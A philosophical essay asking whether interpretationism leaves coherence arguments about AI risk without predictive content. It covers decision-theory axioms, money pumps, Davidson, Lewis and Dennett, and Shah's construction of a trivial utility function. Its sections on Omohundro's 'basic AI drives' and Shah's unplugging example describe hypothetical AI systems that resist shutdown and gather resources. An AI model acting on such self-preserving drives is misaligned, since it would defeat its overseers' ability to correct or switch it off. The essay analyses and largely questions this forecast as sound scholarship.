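# Does interpretationism empty coherence-based arguments about AI risk of predictive content?

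## Expected utility, coherence and the forecast about advanced AI

Coherence arguments come from decision theory, the study of how to choose. They aim to show that anyone whose preferences break certain rules can end up giving away things they value and getting nothing back. Since 2007, some writers on AI risk have used these arguments to forecast that an advanced AI system will follow the rules, and so will behave as if it were maximizing a quantity called expected utility. They argue that such a system will tend to resist shutdown and gather resources. Interpretationism, a view in the philosophy of mind, casts doubt on this forecast. It holds that a system has beliefs and preferences if and only if we can explain its behaviour well by assuming that it is largely rational and attributing them to it. If that is right, the system may count as following the rules only because we assumed it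 was rational when we attributed preferences to it, and we could then predict nothing about the machine from the fact that it follows them.

### Preferences, outcomes and a small gamble

A preference ranks one outcome above another. An outcome is a way things might turn out. We can describe it coarsely (having an apple) or finely (having an apple at noon after refusing a banana). Textbook examples nearly always use coarse descriptions. A utility is a number that represents an outcome's place in the ranking and, when choices involve chance, how far it is from the other outcomes.

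Suppose a traveller would rather spend a week by the sea than in the city, and would rather be in the city than at home. Let the utilities be 10 for the sea, 6 for the city and 0 for home. A travel agent offers either a confirmed ticket to the city or a standby ticket to the sea, which carries a 70% chance of a seat and a 30% chance of staying home. The expected utility of the standby ticket is the sum of each utility multiplied by its probability: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The city ticket has a certain utility of 6, so the traveller should choose standby. If the chance of a seat drops to 50%, the expected utility of the standby ticket falls to 5, and the traveller should choose the city ticket.

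At 60%, the traveller values the two tickets equally. The city's utility of 6 means only that the traveller finds it exactly as good as a 60% chance of the sea and a 40% chance of home. The scale is arbitrary, so doubling every utility and adding one doesn't change the choice: the standby ticket at 70% then has a utility of 15, and the city has 13. Utility also differs from money, because five million dollars need not be worth five times as much to someone as one million.

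The slogan of expected utility theory is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* distinguishes two uses of the theory. Some take it as an account of how people should choose, while classical economists often took it as a description of how people do choose. The forecast about AI is also descriptive, but it describes machines that did not exist when its proponents first made the forecast.

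### The four axioms and what they guarantee

The rules in question are four axioms, and "coherence" here means conformity to them. They apply to outcomes and also to gambles over outcomes.

Completeness holds if, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. A traveller violates completeness if they cannot rank the sea against the city and a small discount on either would not make them prefer it. Transitivity holds if an agent that likes the sea at least as much as the city, and the city at least as much as home, also likes the sea at least as much as home.

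The other two axioms concern chance. Continuity applies when an agent ranks three options, say a trip to the sea above a trip to the city above staying home. The agent must prefer a gamble between the sea and home to a guaranteed trip to the city if the chance of the sea is high enough, and must prefer the city if that chance is low enough. Someone who would refuse the gamble at any risk of staying home, even one in a billion, violates continuity. Independence is the least obvious of the four axioms. If an agent prefers A to B, it must also prefer a gamble that yields A with some probability and C otherwise to one that yields B with the same probability and C otherwise, whatever C is.

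People readily violate independence. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* illustrates this with a version of the Allais paradox. Offered $1 million for certain or a 90% chance of $5 million, most people take the certain million. Offered a 50% chance of $1 million or a 45% chance of $5 million, most take the 45% chance. Yet the second choice is equivalent to flipping a coin and getting nothing on heads or facing the first choice on tails.

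No assignment of utilities fits both answers. Write u for utility. The first answer requires

u($1M) > 0.9 u($5M) + 0.1 u($0).

Halve both sides and add 0.5 u($0), and the result is

0.5 u($1M) + 0.5 u($0) > 0.45 u($5M) + 0.55 u($0),

which is the opposite of the second answer.

What the axioms buy is a representation theorem. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that if an agent's preferences satisfy all four, then there is a way of assigning utilities to outcomes such that the agent prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. The proof follows the pattern of the traveller's tickets:

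1. Give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0.
2. For each outcome in between, find the chance of the best outcome (with the worst as the alternative) that the agent finds exactly as good. Continuity, together with the other axioms, guarantees that there is one. That chance is the outcome's utility: for the city, 0.6.
3. Replace every outcome inside a complicated gamble with its equivalent chance of the best outcome. Independence permits this.
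4. The whole gamble now amounts to one overall chance of the best outcome, and the agent ranks gambles by that chance, which is their expected utility.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In 1954, Leonard Savage proved from a different set of axioms that an agent's own probabilities, as well as its utilities, can be recovered from its preferences.

The theorem concerns how an agent can be described. According to the encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory*, an agent that satisfies the axioms evaluates options "as if she were aiming to maximize expected utility", but she need not perform any such calculation. Yudkowsky's essay gives a good example. A hospital administrator with a fixed budget funds every treatment that costs under $500,000 per life saved and refuses every one that costs over $600,000, and no available treatment falls in between. His decisions fit a price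 of either $510,000 or $590,000 per life, though he may never have let himself think of a figure at all.

### The trader who loses three pence

Nothing said so far explains why an agent would satisfy the axioms, and many people do not. The usual answer is that violating them leaves an agent worse off.

Suppose a trader prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana and an apple to a carrot, and will pay a penny each time to swap an item for one they prefer. The trader starts with an apple and pays a dealer a penny to swap it for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for the apple. The trader now has the same apple but three pence less, and the dealer can begin again.

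This is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable by the agent's own preferences but together leave it with a sure loss. The preferences violate transitivity, and no utilities can represent them, because the banana would need a higher number than the apple, the carrot a higher number than the banana, and the apple a higher number than the carrot. If the trader would rather have money than not, they have done badly by their own preferences, because refusing all three trades would have left them with the apple and the three pence.

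Here, exploiting an agent means using only the structure of its preferences to lead it into a sure loss. A dealer who passes off a rotten apple as fresh cheats the trader but does not exploit them in this sense.

The Allais choices can also be turned into a money pump. Yudkowsky imagines a switch set to the $1 million gamble and a coin flip that decides whether the chooser gets to play. Before the flip, the chooser pays a penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble, preferring a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If the coin lands the right way, moving the switch back makes the $1 million certain, so the chooser pays a second penny to do that. The chooser has then spent two pennies to reach the same position as if they had left the switch alone.

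Neither case determines what the agent should want. The trader could avoid the problem by adopting any consistent ranking of the three fruits, and there are six such rankings even without ties.

### From the money pump to advanced AI

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist whose company was working on self-improving software, applied the argument about these losses to machines. In a talk at the Singularity Summit, Omohundro (2007) conceded that it is hard to argue that an AI with a complicated development must obey a list of axioms. He thought it much easier to argue that an AI loses something by violating them. He therefore described violations as "vulnerabilities", ways in which a system wastes time, energy or other resources by its own standards. An agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive in circles, even if no one is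 trying to exploit it.

Omohundro expected self-improvement to remove these vulnerabilities. He described a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours every day for a month. Evolution would remove that weakness only if birds had lived among shiny bumpers for long enough, because selection acts on situations that arise. A system able to inspect and rewrite itself could anticipate situations it had never met and repair its preferences beforehand. He therefore expected the economists' theory, which describes people rather badly, to describe advanced AI well. In a second talk that autumn, Omohundro (2007) defended completeness on similar grounds, arguing that a system may face a choice between any two outcomes and then has to pick.

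The next step made this an argument about risk. Omohundro held that we can predict what a rational agent will do by finding the action that most increases its expected utility. His standing example was a machine built only to win games of chess. It would try to stop anyone from switching it off, because it could then win no more games, even though no programmer had given it that aim. It would also try to get more computing power and energy, because these would help it win more games. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) called such tendencies "drives" and claimed that they would appear in sufficiently advanced systems of any design unless something explicitly counteracted them. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) allowed that a system would remove its irrationalities only where doing so did not take too many resources.

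Yudkowsky's version relies less on self-modification. *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, which he wrote in 2015 for the online encyclopedia project Arbital, starts with a traveller who pays $50 for each of three taxi rides and ends up back in the starting city, $150 poorer. Many different pressures would tend to eliminate such behaviour. The programmers would dislike the expense, a training process that rewards good results would penalise the waste, and the system itself might notice. These pressures can work without any knowledge of decision theory, as long as someone or something registers the loss.

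His conclusion is also more guarded than Omohundro's. He does not predict perfect coherence, because it takes more computation than any real system has. He predicts that people will not be able to name in advance any large violation of coherence that a highly optimized system will commit, reasoning that a violation simple enough for people to foresee is easy enough for the system to remove. He allows for exceptions, including unusual designs and incoherence that never leaves the system worse off.

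The philosopher Adam Bales has put the reasoning of both writers into a form in which one can examine each part separately. Riley Harris, in a summary of Bales's paper *Will AI avoid exploitation?* for the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre, lists the claims it needs. Bales has in mind systems roughly as capable as people, or more so, across a wide range of intellectual work. With his names for them, the premises are these:

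1. Exploitability: an agent that violates any of the four axioms is open to exploitation.
2. Avoidance: advanced AI will not be open to exploitation.
3. Informativeness: knowing that advanced AI acts as if maximizing expected utility helps to predict what it will do.

The first two premises together imply that advanced AI will satisfy the axioms. With the representation theorem, they also imply that one can describe such a system as maximizing expected utility. The third premise plays no part in that deduction, but the argument includes it because a true description of a future machine is of little use to people preparing for the machine unless they can also use it to predict something about what the machine will do. Bales sets out the argument to reject it, and thinks all three premises are false.

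### What a forecast has to exclude

A claim has predictive content if it rules out some of the things a system might do, or makes them less probable. Suppose an engineer is about to deploy an AI agent in a market and thinks there is a 20% chance that it will pay to trade round a loop like the fruit trader's if a dealer offers one. She then learns something about the agent that lowers her estimate to 2%. What she learned has predictive content, even though it doesn't rule out the loop. If she had learned only that the agent will make whichever trades it makes, none of her estimates would have changed.

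A claim can be true and sound like a forecast, yet have no predictive content. "The bachelors of 2040 will be unmarried" mentions a date and a population, but no census could support or refute it, because bachelors are unmarried by definition.

The forecast that advanced AI will be coherent seems much less open to that complaint. The fruit trader really does lose three pence, and a forecast that advanced AI will not behave like the trader seems to exclude something definite. But people have doubted the argument for years. In AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), Katja Grace records the objection that any history of behaviour is consistent with some utility function. Interpretationism raises another doubt, about how people come to attribute preferences to a machine.

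The story of the fruit trader stipulated what the trader preferred, but an observer of a real machine has to infer what it prefers, if it prefers anything, from a series of events in which an apple goes out, a banana comes in and a penny changes hands. One observer might conclude that the machine has circular preferences. Another, who holds that preferences must be largely coherent to count as preferences, would reject that conclusion and look for a better one. The machine's tastes may have changed between trades, it may value the swapping itself, or it may have no preferences about fruit. If interpreters only ever attribute preferences in coherent patterns, does the claim that advanced AI will be coherent predict anything?

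## Interpretationism: rationality as a condition of having preferences

An observer who tries to work out what a machine prefers by watching it swap fruit faces a small version of a problem that the American philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis raised about people in the early 1970s. They asked how we could work out what someone believes, wants and means by their words if we started out knowing nothing about their mind, and they called this problem radical interpretation. Both philosophers concluded that we have to presume the person is largely rational, and that this presumption is part of the concepts of belief and desire.

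### Charity and the radical interpreter

*Radical Misinterpretation* (Elliott 2023) lays out the problem as Lewis posed it. An interpreter starts out knowing every physical fact about Karl, an ordinary man, including how his body works, what surrounds him and how he would have moved if things had gone differently. She knows nothing about what he thinks or what his words mean, and she has to derive his beliefs and desires from the physical facts alone.

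In *Belief and the basis of meaning*, Davidson (1974) gave the interpreter less information. She does not understand the speaker's language and has no detailed knowledge of what the speaker believes or intends. Suppose the speaker makes the same short sound whenever it rains. The interpreter could work out that the sound means "it's raining" if she knew that the speaker believed it was raining and was reporting the fact, and she could work out what the speaker believed if she knew what the sound meant. She knows neither, so she has to work out both together.

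There are too many ways to do this, because an interpreter can make almost any translation fit by attributing strange enough beliefs to the speaker. For example, the sound could mean "it's sunny" if the speaker is wrong about the weather every time. Davidson's solution was the principle of charity, which requires an interpreter to attribute attitudes that make the speaker largely rational and largely right about their surroundings. If the speaker is usually right about the weather, the sound probably means that it's raining.

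Even if interpreters must follow the rule of charity and presume that people are rational in order to understand them, it doesn't follow that people are rational. Davidson reached that conclusion through a claim about what beliefs and desires are. On his view, as Elliott describes it, having certain beliefs and desires just is being someone to whom an interpreter who followed the rules would attribute them. If no interpretation makes a creature mostly rational, it has no beliefs or desires. This is the thesis of constitutive rationality: being largely rational is part of what it is to have beliefs and preferences.

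### The experiments behind Davidson's thesis

In the 1950s, Davidson had treated the rationality of people's choices as a testable hypothesis. *Reclaiming Davidson's Methodological Rationalism as Galilean Idealization in Psychology* (Lee 2010) describes Davidson's gambling experiments with the philosopher Patrick Suppes. They faced a problem much like the one about the speaker and the rain. Someone who bets on a horse may think it likely to win, or may think it a long shot but badly want the prize. If we knew either the person's probabilities or their utilities, we could infer the other from their bets, but the bets alone don't seem to give us either.

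Davidson and Suppes did not want to assume that people's own probabilities match the objective ones. They turned instead to a method that the philosopher Frank Ramsey had devised in 1926, which extracts probabilities and utilities from the same set of choices. With some illustrative sums of money, it works like this:

1. Find an event that the subject considers as likely as not. Offer a choice between a gamble that pays $11 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and a gamble that pays nothing if it happens and $11 if it doesn't. If the subject is indifferent, and p is the subject's probability for the event, then p × u($11) + (1 − p) × u($0) = p × u($0) + (1 − p) × u($11). Provided the subject values $11 and nothing differently, this is true only if p is one half.
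2. Use that event to measure utilities. Let nothing have a utility of 0 and $11 a utility of 1. If the subject is indifferent between the first gamble and $4 for certain, then $4 has a utility of 0.5. If the subject is also indifferent between an even chance of $4 or nothing and $1.50 for certain, then $1.50 has a utility of 0.25.
3. Use the utilities to measure other probabilities. If the subject is indifferent between $1.50 for certain and a bet that pays $11 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise, the subject's probability for rain is 25%.

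The method works only if the subject maximizes expected utility, values each sum the same from one gamble to the next and has transitive preferences. In their 1957 book on the experiments, Davidson, Suppes and the psychologist Sydney Siegel treated these assumptions as simplifications that might prove false. If the model made false predictions, they said, they would have to revise the model, the way they had applied it, or both. Coherence was a prediction in these experiments, since the experimenters described the outcomes in advance, as sums of money, and some patterns of choice would have refuted the claim that people's choices satisfy the axioms.

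The predictions failed in experiments that Davidson ran with Merrill Carlsmith, in which people made choices over a number of sessions. Some of their early choices were circular, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. These circular choices gradually disappeared, and after six sessions everyone was close to perfectly consistent, although nobody had rewarded or corrected them. Merely making choices had changed their later choices, which Ramsey's theory could not predict because it assumes fixed preferences. Yet when Davidson combined each person's choices from all the sessions, and assumed that they preferred the option they had chosen more often in each pair, he found almost no inconsistencies. He could not construct a formal theory to explain this, and he gave up experimental psychology.

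By 1974, he had come to think the experiments showed how easily we can find a consistent pattern in people's choices. We can put the early circles down to lapses of attention or execution. He also doubted that we could say what would convince us that someone, at a single time, preferred a to b, b to c and c to a. He compared this to measuring weight. It is hard to describe an experiment that would persuade us that one thing is heavier than a second, the second heavier than a third, and the third heavier than the first, because we rely on that never happening when we assign weights. He thought we rely on coherence similarly when we attribute preferences, though he granted that the case was less extreme.

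Lee thinks Davidson drew the wrong lesson. Choices that become more consistent over time support the idea that preferences are transitive in the long run. Davidson could have kept transitivity as an idealization, like the frictionless plane in physics, and corrected it as evidence came in. Instead he made it a presupposition that no evidence could correct. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky later found that people reverse their choice between the same two gambles when an experimenter describes them differently. The 1957 method could not have detected such a reversal, because it counted people as indifferent between two gambles if they chose the first on one occasion and the second on another.

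That scoring rule is a small example of coherence by attribution, since one kind of inconsistency could never show up in the data. But Lee's criticism doesn't settle whether Davidson was right about preferences, because Davidson's comparison with weight depends on whether we can make sense of someone with circular preferences, not on what happened in the experiments. The fruit trader's story can't settle that either, because it stipulates such preferences, while Davidson questioned what evidence could show that a real person had them.

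### Lewis on fit and humanity

Lewis began from folk psychology, the mostly unspoken principles by which ordinary people explain and predict one another. He held that beliefs and desires are whatever inner states play the roles these principles describe. Most of those roles are rational. People tend to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if their beliefs were true, and to revise their beliefs when they see evidence against them.

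For Lewis, an interpreter assigns contents to Karl's inner states, interpreting one as a belief that it is raining, for example, and another as a desire for coffee. Elliott compares this to putting numbers on temperatures. The contents help us keep track of what Karl's states do, as the numbers do for which things are hotter and by how much.

Lewis proposed two kinds of principle for choosing the labels. One kind, principles of fit, connects the labels to causes and effects. In his simplified example, P is Karl's initial probabilities and U is his utilities, both assigned to complete ways the world might be. Any stream of evidence e that might reach Karl would put him in some state, and that state would cause him to do something. P and U fit Karl if, for every e, what he would do has at least as high an expected utility, given U and P updated on e, as anything else he could do.

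"Every e" includes evidence that Karl never receives. In Elliott's example, Karl may be afraid of clowns even if the circus never comes to town, because he would run at the sight of red noses and silly shoes. Saying that he is afraid of clowns is therefore an attribution claim that covers behaviour we have not yet seen. If the circus did come and Karl stood laughing, we would have reason to think we had been wrong about him.

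Fit alone leaves many possible interpretations, and philosophers dispute whether anything can narrow them down to one. Lewis added principles of humanity, which favour attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who has lived Karl's life. For example, they count against attributing to Karl a basic craving for a saucer of mud, or a desire to live long only if he wasn't born on a Monday.

According to Elliott, many philosophers have misread Lewis as saying that Karl has whichever attitudes would make him as rational as possible. Elliott finds no passage in which Lewis says this. Lewis distinguished the ideal rationality we would like to achieve from the near-enough rationality we expect of one another. Ideal rationality takes enormous amounts of memory and calculation, so people cut corners, and everyone knows that they do. So an interpretation that made Karl a flawless calculator would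 be a bad one.

Elliott says that even if Karl were ideally rational, his preferences would only have to be ones that could arise from at least one coherent set of beliefs and desires. It is also a misreading of Lewis to say that he needed Karl's preferences to satisfy every axiom of a representation theorem. These theorems often use stronger axioms than coherence requires, to guarantee that only one set of probabilities and utilities fits. One such axiom requires preferences over infinitely many propositions.

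### Dennett on prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in work that he began publishing in 1971, held that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by taking what he called the intentional stance. This means treating the system as a rational agent and working out what it would do given its beliefs and desires. For example, it is usually much easier to predict a chess computer's next move by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules, and asking what a good player would do in its position, than by studying its program or the physics of its circuits. For Dennett, the correct attribution of beliefs and desires is the one that predicts best, and we need not find anything inside the machine that looks like a desire to win.

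On Dennett's view, a system needs only as much rationality to have preferences as successful prediction requires. A chess program that plays well but always mishandles one rare ending still wants to win, on this view. We would predict its moves in that ending better by looking at how its programmers designed it.

### How much coherence is enough

Davidson's statements vary on how much rationality a person needs to have preferences. In 1973, he required only that an interpreter be able to see the person as mostly rational. In the 1980s, he made room for more irrationality by dividing the mind into parts, so that beliefs in one part could contradict beliefs in another as long as each part was more coherent than the whole. Yet in 2001 he wrote that a single failure of transitivity would make the whole theory false and leave us no grounds to speak of preferences at all, which, taken literally,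 requires perfect transitivity.

A demand this strict would leave very few people with preferences. The philosopher Lara Buchak describes this problem in her handbook chapter *Decision Theory*. If anyone whose choices do not fit expected utility theory is unintelligible, then actual people are unintelligible, because they violate the theory. But the aim was to capture how we make sense of one another, so actual people are supposed to be intelligible.

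Buchak's solution is to interpret a person's preferences as a whole. If someone gets up at seven most mornings to go running but occasionally sleeps through her alarm, we say that she prefers to exercise in the morning and sometimes fails to, not that she has a different preference on the days she oversleeps. More generally, the interpreter should find the coherent set of preferences closest to the person's actual ones and infer her beliefs and desires from that set. If no coherent set is close, the interpreter should conclude that she is unintelligible and is not acting intentionally.

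Elliott cites Buchak as one of those who misread Lewis, and the two approaches do differ. Buchak's interpreter compares a person with an ideally rational counterpart and treats every departure as a lapse, whereas Lewis's compares the person with what we ordinarily expect of people, which includes some forgetfulness and muddle. Both would attribute preferences to someone who gives the usual pair of answers to the Allais gambles, and so violates independence, but not to something whose behaviour had no coherent pattern at all.

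Buchak identifies an interpretive use of decision theory, in addition to the normative and descriptive ones. An interpretive theorist assumes that a person more or less satisfies the axioms in order to discover what they believe and want. A normative theorist applies the axioms to all of the person's preferences, and a descriptive theorist will give up expected utility theory if another model fits people's choices better. This distinction helps explain why people can agree about the mathematics and disagree about what it shows.

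Kahneman and Tversky found, for instance, that people who expect to receive $2,000 treat anything less as a loss. A descriptive theorist would include this reference point in the model. An interpretive theorist might regard it as a distortion and attribute to these people the steadier values of their ideal counterparts. Buchak accepts that this approach has limits. If what people seemed to want changed whenever the options were presented differently, the interpretive theorist would have no stable desires to attribute to them.

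One cannot support a descriptive claim, such as the forecast about advanced AI, merely by pointing out that interpreters assume coherence.

### Preferences as summaries of choice and as inner states

When many economists say that someone prefers tea to coffee, they mean only that the person chooses tea, or would choose it, when offered both. On this view, utilities and probabilities summarize the pattern of such choices and do not describe anything in the mind. Most philosophers of decision theory favor a mentalistic reading, on which a preference is a state of mind, such as the judgement that one option is better all things considered.

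Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends the economists and argues that even people who want to explain choices by beliefs and desires should side with them. When we explain why someone drank from a mug, we mention a desire for coffee. Decision theory needs preferences about far more specific outcomes, such as having coffee in the morning when one isn't running late and there is enough left for one's flatmate. Thoma thinks it is often implausible that people have mental states that specific, and if preferences only summarize choices, we needn't suppose that they do. We can then also apply the theory to habitual and impulsive choices, and to the choices of rats and pigeons, without assuming the same psychology in every case. She concedes that the theorist's description of the options must be consistent with the chooser's beliefs about them.

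Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that the mentalistic reading is better for describing how people choose, but that we need the economists' reading to say how they ought to choose. He and Thoma thus disagree about which reading to use when explaining actual behaviour.

Unlike economists of this kind, interpretationists use preferences to explain choices, and they attribute preferences together with beliefs. An example from Elliott shows why this matters. Karl is cycling along a two-lane path and sees another cyclist coming towards him in his lane. He would most like to change lanes. His second choice is to carry on and let the other cyclist go round him, and his last is to stop. Now suppose that a fallen tree blocks the other lane. Karl stops, because he can't change lanes and the other cyclist can't go round him. The tree has changed what he expects to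 happen if he carries on, but if we looked only at his choice, we might conclude that he had preferred stopping all along.

The two views also treat circular choices differently. Once an economist has settled how to describe the options, someone who chooses as the fruit trader did has observably violated transitivity. An interpretationist can still say that one of the choices was a slip, or that the person's beliefs changed between choices.

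A realist about preferences holds that they are inner states that cause behaviour, so examining the inside of a person or machine might reveal circular preferences. But a realist can also accept constitutive rationality, as Lewis did. He called himself a robust realist, and thought that an inner state counts as a particular belief because of the role it typically plays in creatures of the same kind. Karl might therefore believe he is a fool because he is in the state that plays that belief's role in other people, even if the best interpretation of Karl alone would not include the belief. Lewis's 1974 paper, written as a conversation with Davidson, obscured this point, and Lewis later judged it too behaviouristic. Strictly speaking, Lewis was not an interpretationist, because he did not think that Karl's own behaviour settles what Karl believes. But he agreed with Davidson that nothing could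 have beliefs and desires unless such states normally made those who had them behave fairly rationally.

### Interpretationism applied to language models

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, apply interpretationism to large language models. Their formulation covers intentions as well as beliefs and desires. On their account, a hypothesis explains a system's behaviour well, roughly, if it is sufficiently simpler than the alternatives and makes sufficiently accurate predictions in a wide enough range of circumstances, including ones that never arise.

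They illustrate this by explaining why people have desires and apples do not. Saying that an apple fell because it wanted to reach the ground is no simpler than explaining the fall by gravity, and it would predict less accurately what the apple would do in other circumstances. But when someone buys a coffee, saying that they wanted coffee and believed that this was the way to get it is vastly simpler than an explanation in terms of their cells, and the cellular explanation would not predict better by enough to make up for its complexity.

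Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and state true facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The description fits Robespierre. The name had presumably never referred to him in the model's training data, so it is hard to explain the answer as the model passing on what people had already written, as a library does. If we suppose that the model intended the name to refer to Robespierre, we can explain what it wrote and predict how it would answer further questions about Starlight.

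They conclude that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should take examples like this as evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They do not claim to have proved that models have intentions. Interpretationism is controversial, and they say it would take much more work to establish how reliably models can do such things.

The claim about Robespierre could turn out to be wrong. If the model went on to say that Starlight was a composer who died in old age, we would have reason to doubt that it had meant Robespierre. We might then try attributing other intentions to it, each time assuming that it was largely rational. If none of them explained its answers well, an interpretationist would conclude that the model had no intentions, rather than thoroughly irrational ones.

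## Why any course of behaviour fits some utility function

An interpretationist refuses to attribute preferences to a system if no attribution explains its behaviour well. Expected utility theory on its own has no such restriction. Whatever a machine does, we can write down a utility function that it maximizes, even if we don't know how it works or whether it wants anything. So the forecast that advanced AI will behave as if maximizing expected utility seems to rule out no behaviour.

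### Utility 1 for whatever the machine does

Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, shows how to find such a function. He supposes that we know a system's entire policy. A policy is a rule that gives the system's next action after every possible history, and a history is the sequence of actions it has taken and observations it has received so far. He then defines utility over histories and actions:

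U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and U(h, a) = 0 otherwise.

By definition, the system always takes the action its policy gives, so it collects a utility of 1 at every step. No policy can collect more than 1 at any step, and a policy that acts differently at some step collects 0 there. The system therefore maximizes U.

One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches. Here U assigns 1 to each twitch, whatever the history, and 0 to any other action. Over ten steps the robot scores 10, while a robot that paused once to pick up a coin would score 9. The twitching robot's policy also has the highest possible expected utility when its surroundings are uncertain, because it twitches whatever it observes and every twitch scores 1.

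Shah's other examples are an agent that always chooses the action starting with the letter "A" and an agent that follows a randomly generated table of actions. Like the twitching robot, neither pursues a goal in any ordinary sense. Shah also does not see a way to exploit any of the three, since it is hard to say what would count as a loss for the twitching robot. Yet all three maximize expected utility, so being able to describe a system as an expected-utility maximizer is not enough to show that it has goals.

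Shah argues that a system this aimless could still be intelligent, because it could have accurate beliefs about how the world will develop, and about how to change it, without ever acting on them. He agrees that no one would build such a machine. But that is a fact about the people who build AI, and he is criticizing an argument that appeals only to the system's intelligence.

### A correction to the construction

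The definition of U fails if a system's actions affect how long it keeps running. Suppose an attendant will unplug the twitching robot after three steps unless it rolls out of reach at the third, in which case it can run for ten. The robot only twitches, so the attendant unplugs it after three steps and it scores 3. A robot that twitched twice, rolled away and then twitched seven more times would score 2 + 0 + 7 = 9. So the twitching robot does not maximize U, because maximizing U would require it to avoid being unplugged.

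A reader pointed out this problem in the comments on Shah's essay and suggested keeping utility at 0 for every step after the first deviation. The robot that rolls away then scores only 2 out of a possible 3. Shah accepted the point. He had assumed a process that never ends, in which case either version works.

The reader had co-written *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), which Shah had cited for an earlier form of the construction. The paper considers whether some reward function would always lead an AI agent to behave as its user intends. A reward function is a rule for scoring an agent during training, and here it serves as the utility function. Let H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as intended. If H is not empty, we can reward the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H. Any policy that maximizes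 this reward stays within H.

Leike and colleagues called this example trivial, and warned that a real system might be unable to represent such a reward function or to learn it from a reasonable amount of data. They still found the result encouraging, because it meant that some reward function makes the desired behaviour optimal, whatever that behaviour is. But if every behaviour is optimal under some utility function, then "it will maximize some utility function" is true of a machine whatever it does, so that claim alone can't help a forecaster predict its behaviour.

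### The fruit trader's pennies, well spent

Bales uses this result to reject Informativeness, the premise that describing advanced AI as an expected-utility maximizer helps to predict what it will do. Expected utility theory does not specify an agent's probabilities or utilities, and we can fit any behaviour by choosing them suitably. He concludes that the theory is informative only if we restrict which utilities we may attribute to an agent, for instance by allowing only fairly simple ones.

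He illustrates the problem with the fruit trader, whose three swaps seemed to violate transitivity. But the trader may prefer a banana at time 1 to an apple at time 1, a carrot at time 2 to a banana at time 2, and an apple at time 3 to a carrot at time 3. These preferences involve six different outcomes, so they don't form a cycle.

With the right utilities, every penny was well spent. Suppose the trader gets two pence worth of satisfaction from having a banana at time 1, the same from a carrot at time 2 and the same from an apple at time 3, and none from any other fruit at those times. The possible courses of action then compare as follows:

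| Trades made | Satisfaction | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2p (the apple at time 3) | 0p | 2p |
| First only | 2p | 1p | 1p |
| First two | 4p | 2p | 2p |
| All three | 6p | 3p | 3p |

The trader does best by making all three trades, so it was reasonable to pay the dealer for them. The fruit and the money changed hands exactly as before, and only our description of the trader's options is different.

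### Coarse and fine outcomes

The redescription works because a cycle needs the same outcome to appear more than once. In the original story, the apple the trader gives up in the first trade and the apple he gets back in the third are the same outcome. Once we attach times, they are different outcomes, and the trader can consistently rank the earlier one low and the later one high.

Shah's construction goes as far as possible in this direction by treating complete histories as outcomes, where a history includes everything the system has done and observed. When the system chooses one history over the others open to it, we rank the chosen one higher. It will never face that choice again, so nothing it does later can conflict with the ranking.

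With coarser outcomes, behaviour can conflict with a utility function. Suppose the trader cares only about the fruit and money left at the end of the day. Whether the trader makes all three trades or refuses them, the day ends with an apple, but making them loses three pence. No utility function over those outcomes that ranks more money above less can justify the trades. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* depends on a similar restriction, because its proof assigns reward only to the final state. If we could also choose the rewards at earlier steps freely, the theorem would lose its content.

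If we describe outcomes coarsely, some people with sensible preferences would violate the axioms. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, discusses an example from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains and stay at home. Choosing Rome over the mountains doesn't seem cowardly to him, because visiting Rome is cultured.

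If we count staying at home as a single outcome, Maurice's preferences are circular, though it is hard to call him irrational. Splitting that outcome in two removes the cycle. Maurice ranks staying at home without being a coward first, then Rome, then mountaineering, then staying at home as a coward. This ranking is transitive and seems to capture what he cares about.

Unfortunately, we can do the same for anyone. Filipović imagines an investor called Herb, whose only aim is a higher return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen but likes it when the alternative is Renault. He seems confused. But if "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different outcomes, his preferences are transitive too. In general, when someone prefers A to B,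 B to C and C to A, we can remove the cycle by splitting A into "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C".

The philosopher James Dreier posed the resulting dilemma in 1996. If we describe outcomes coarsely, someone's behaviour can show that they violate the axioms, but people like Maurice, who seem perfectly sensible, count as irrational. If we may describe outcomes as finely as we like, Maurice no longer counts as irrational, but neither does anyone else. Dreier thought fine descriptions raised a deeper problem than the one they solved.

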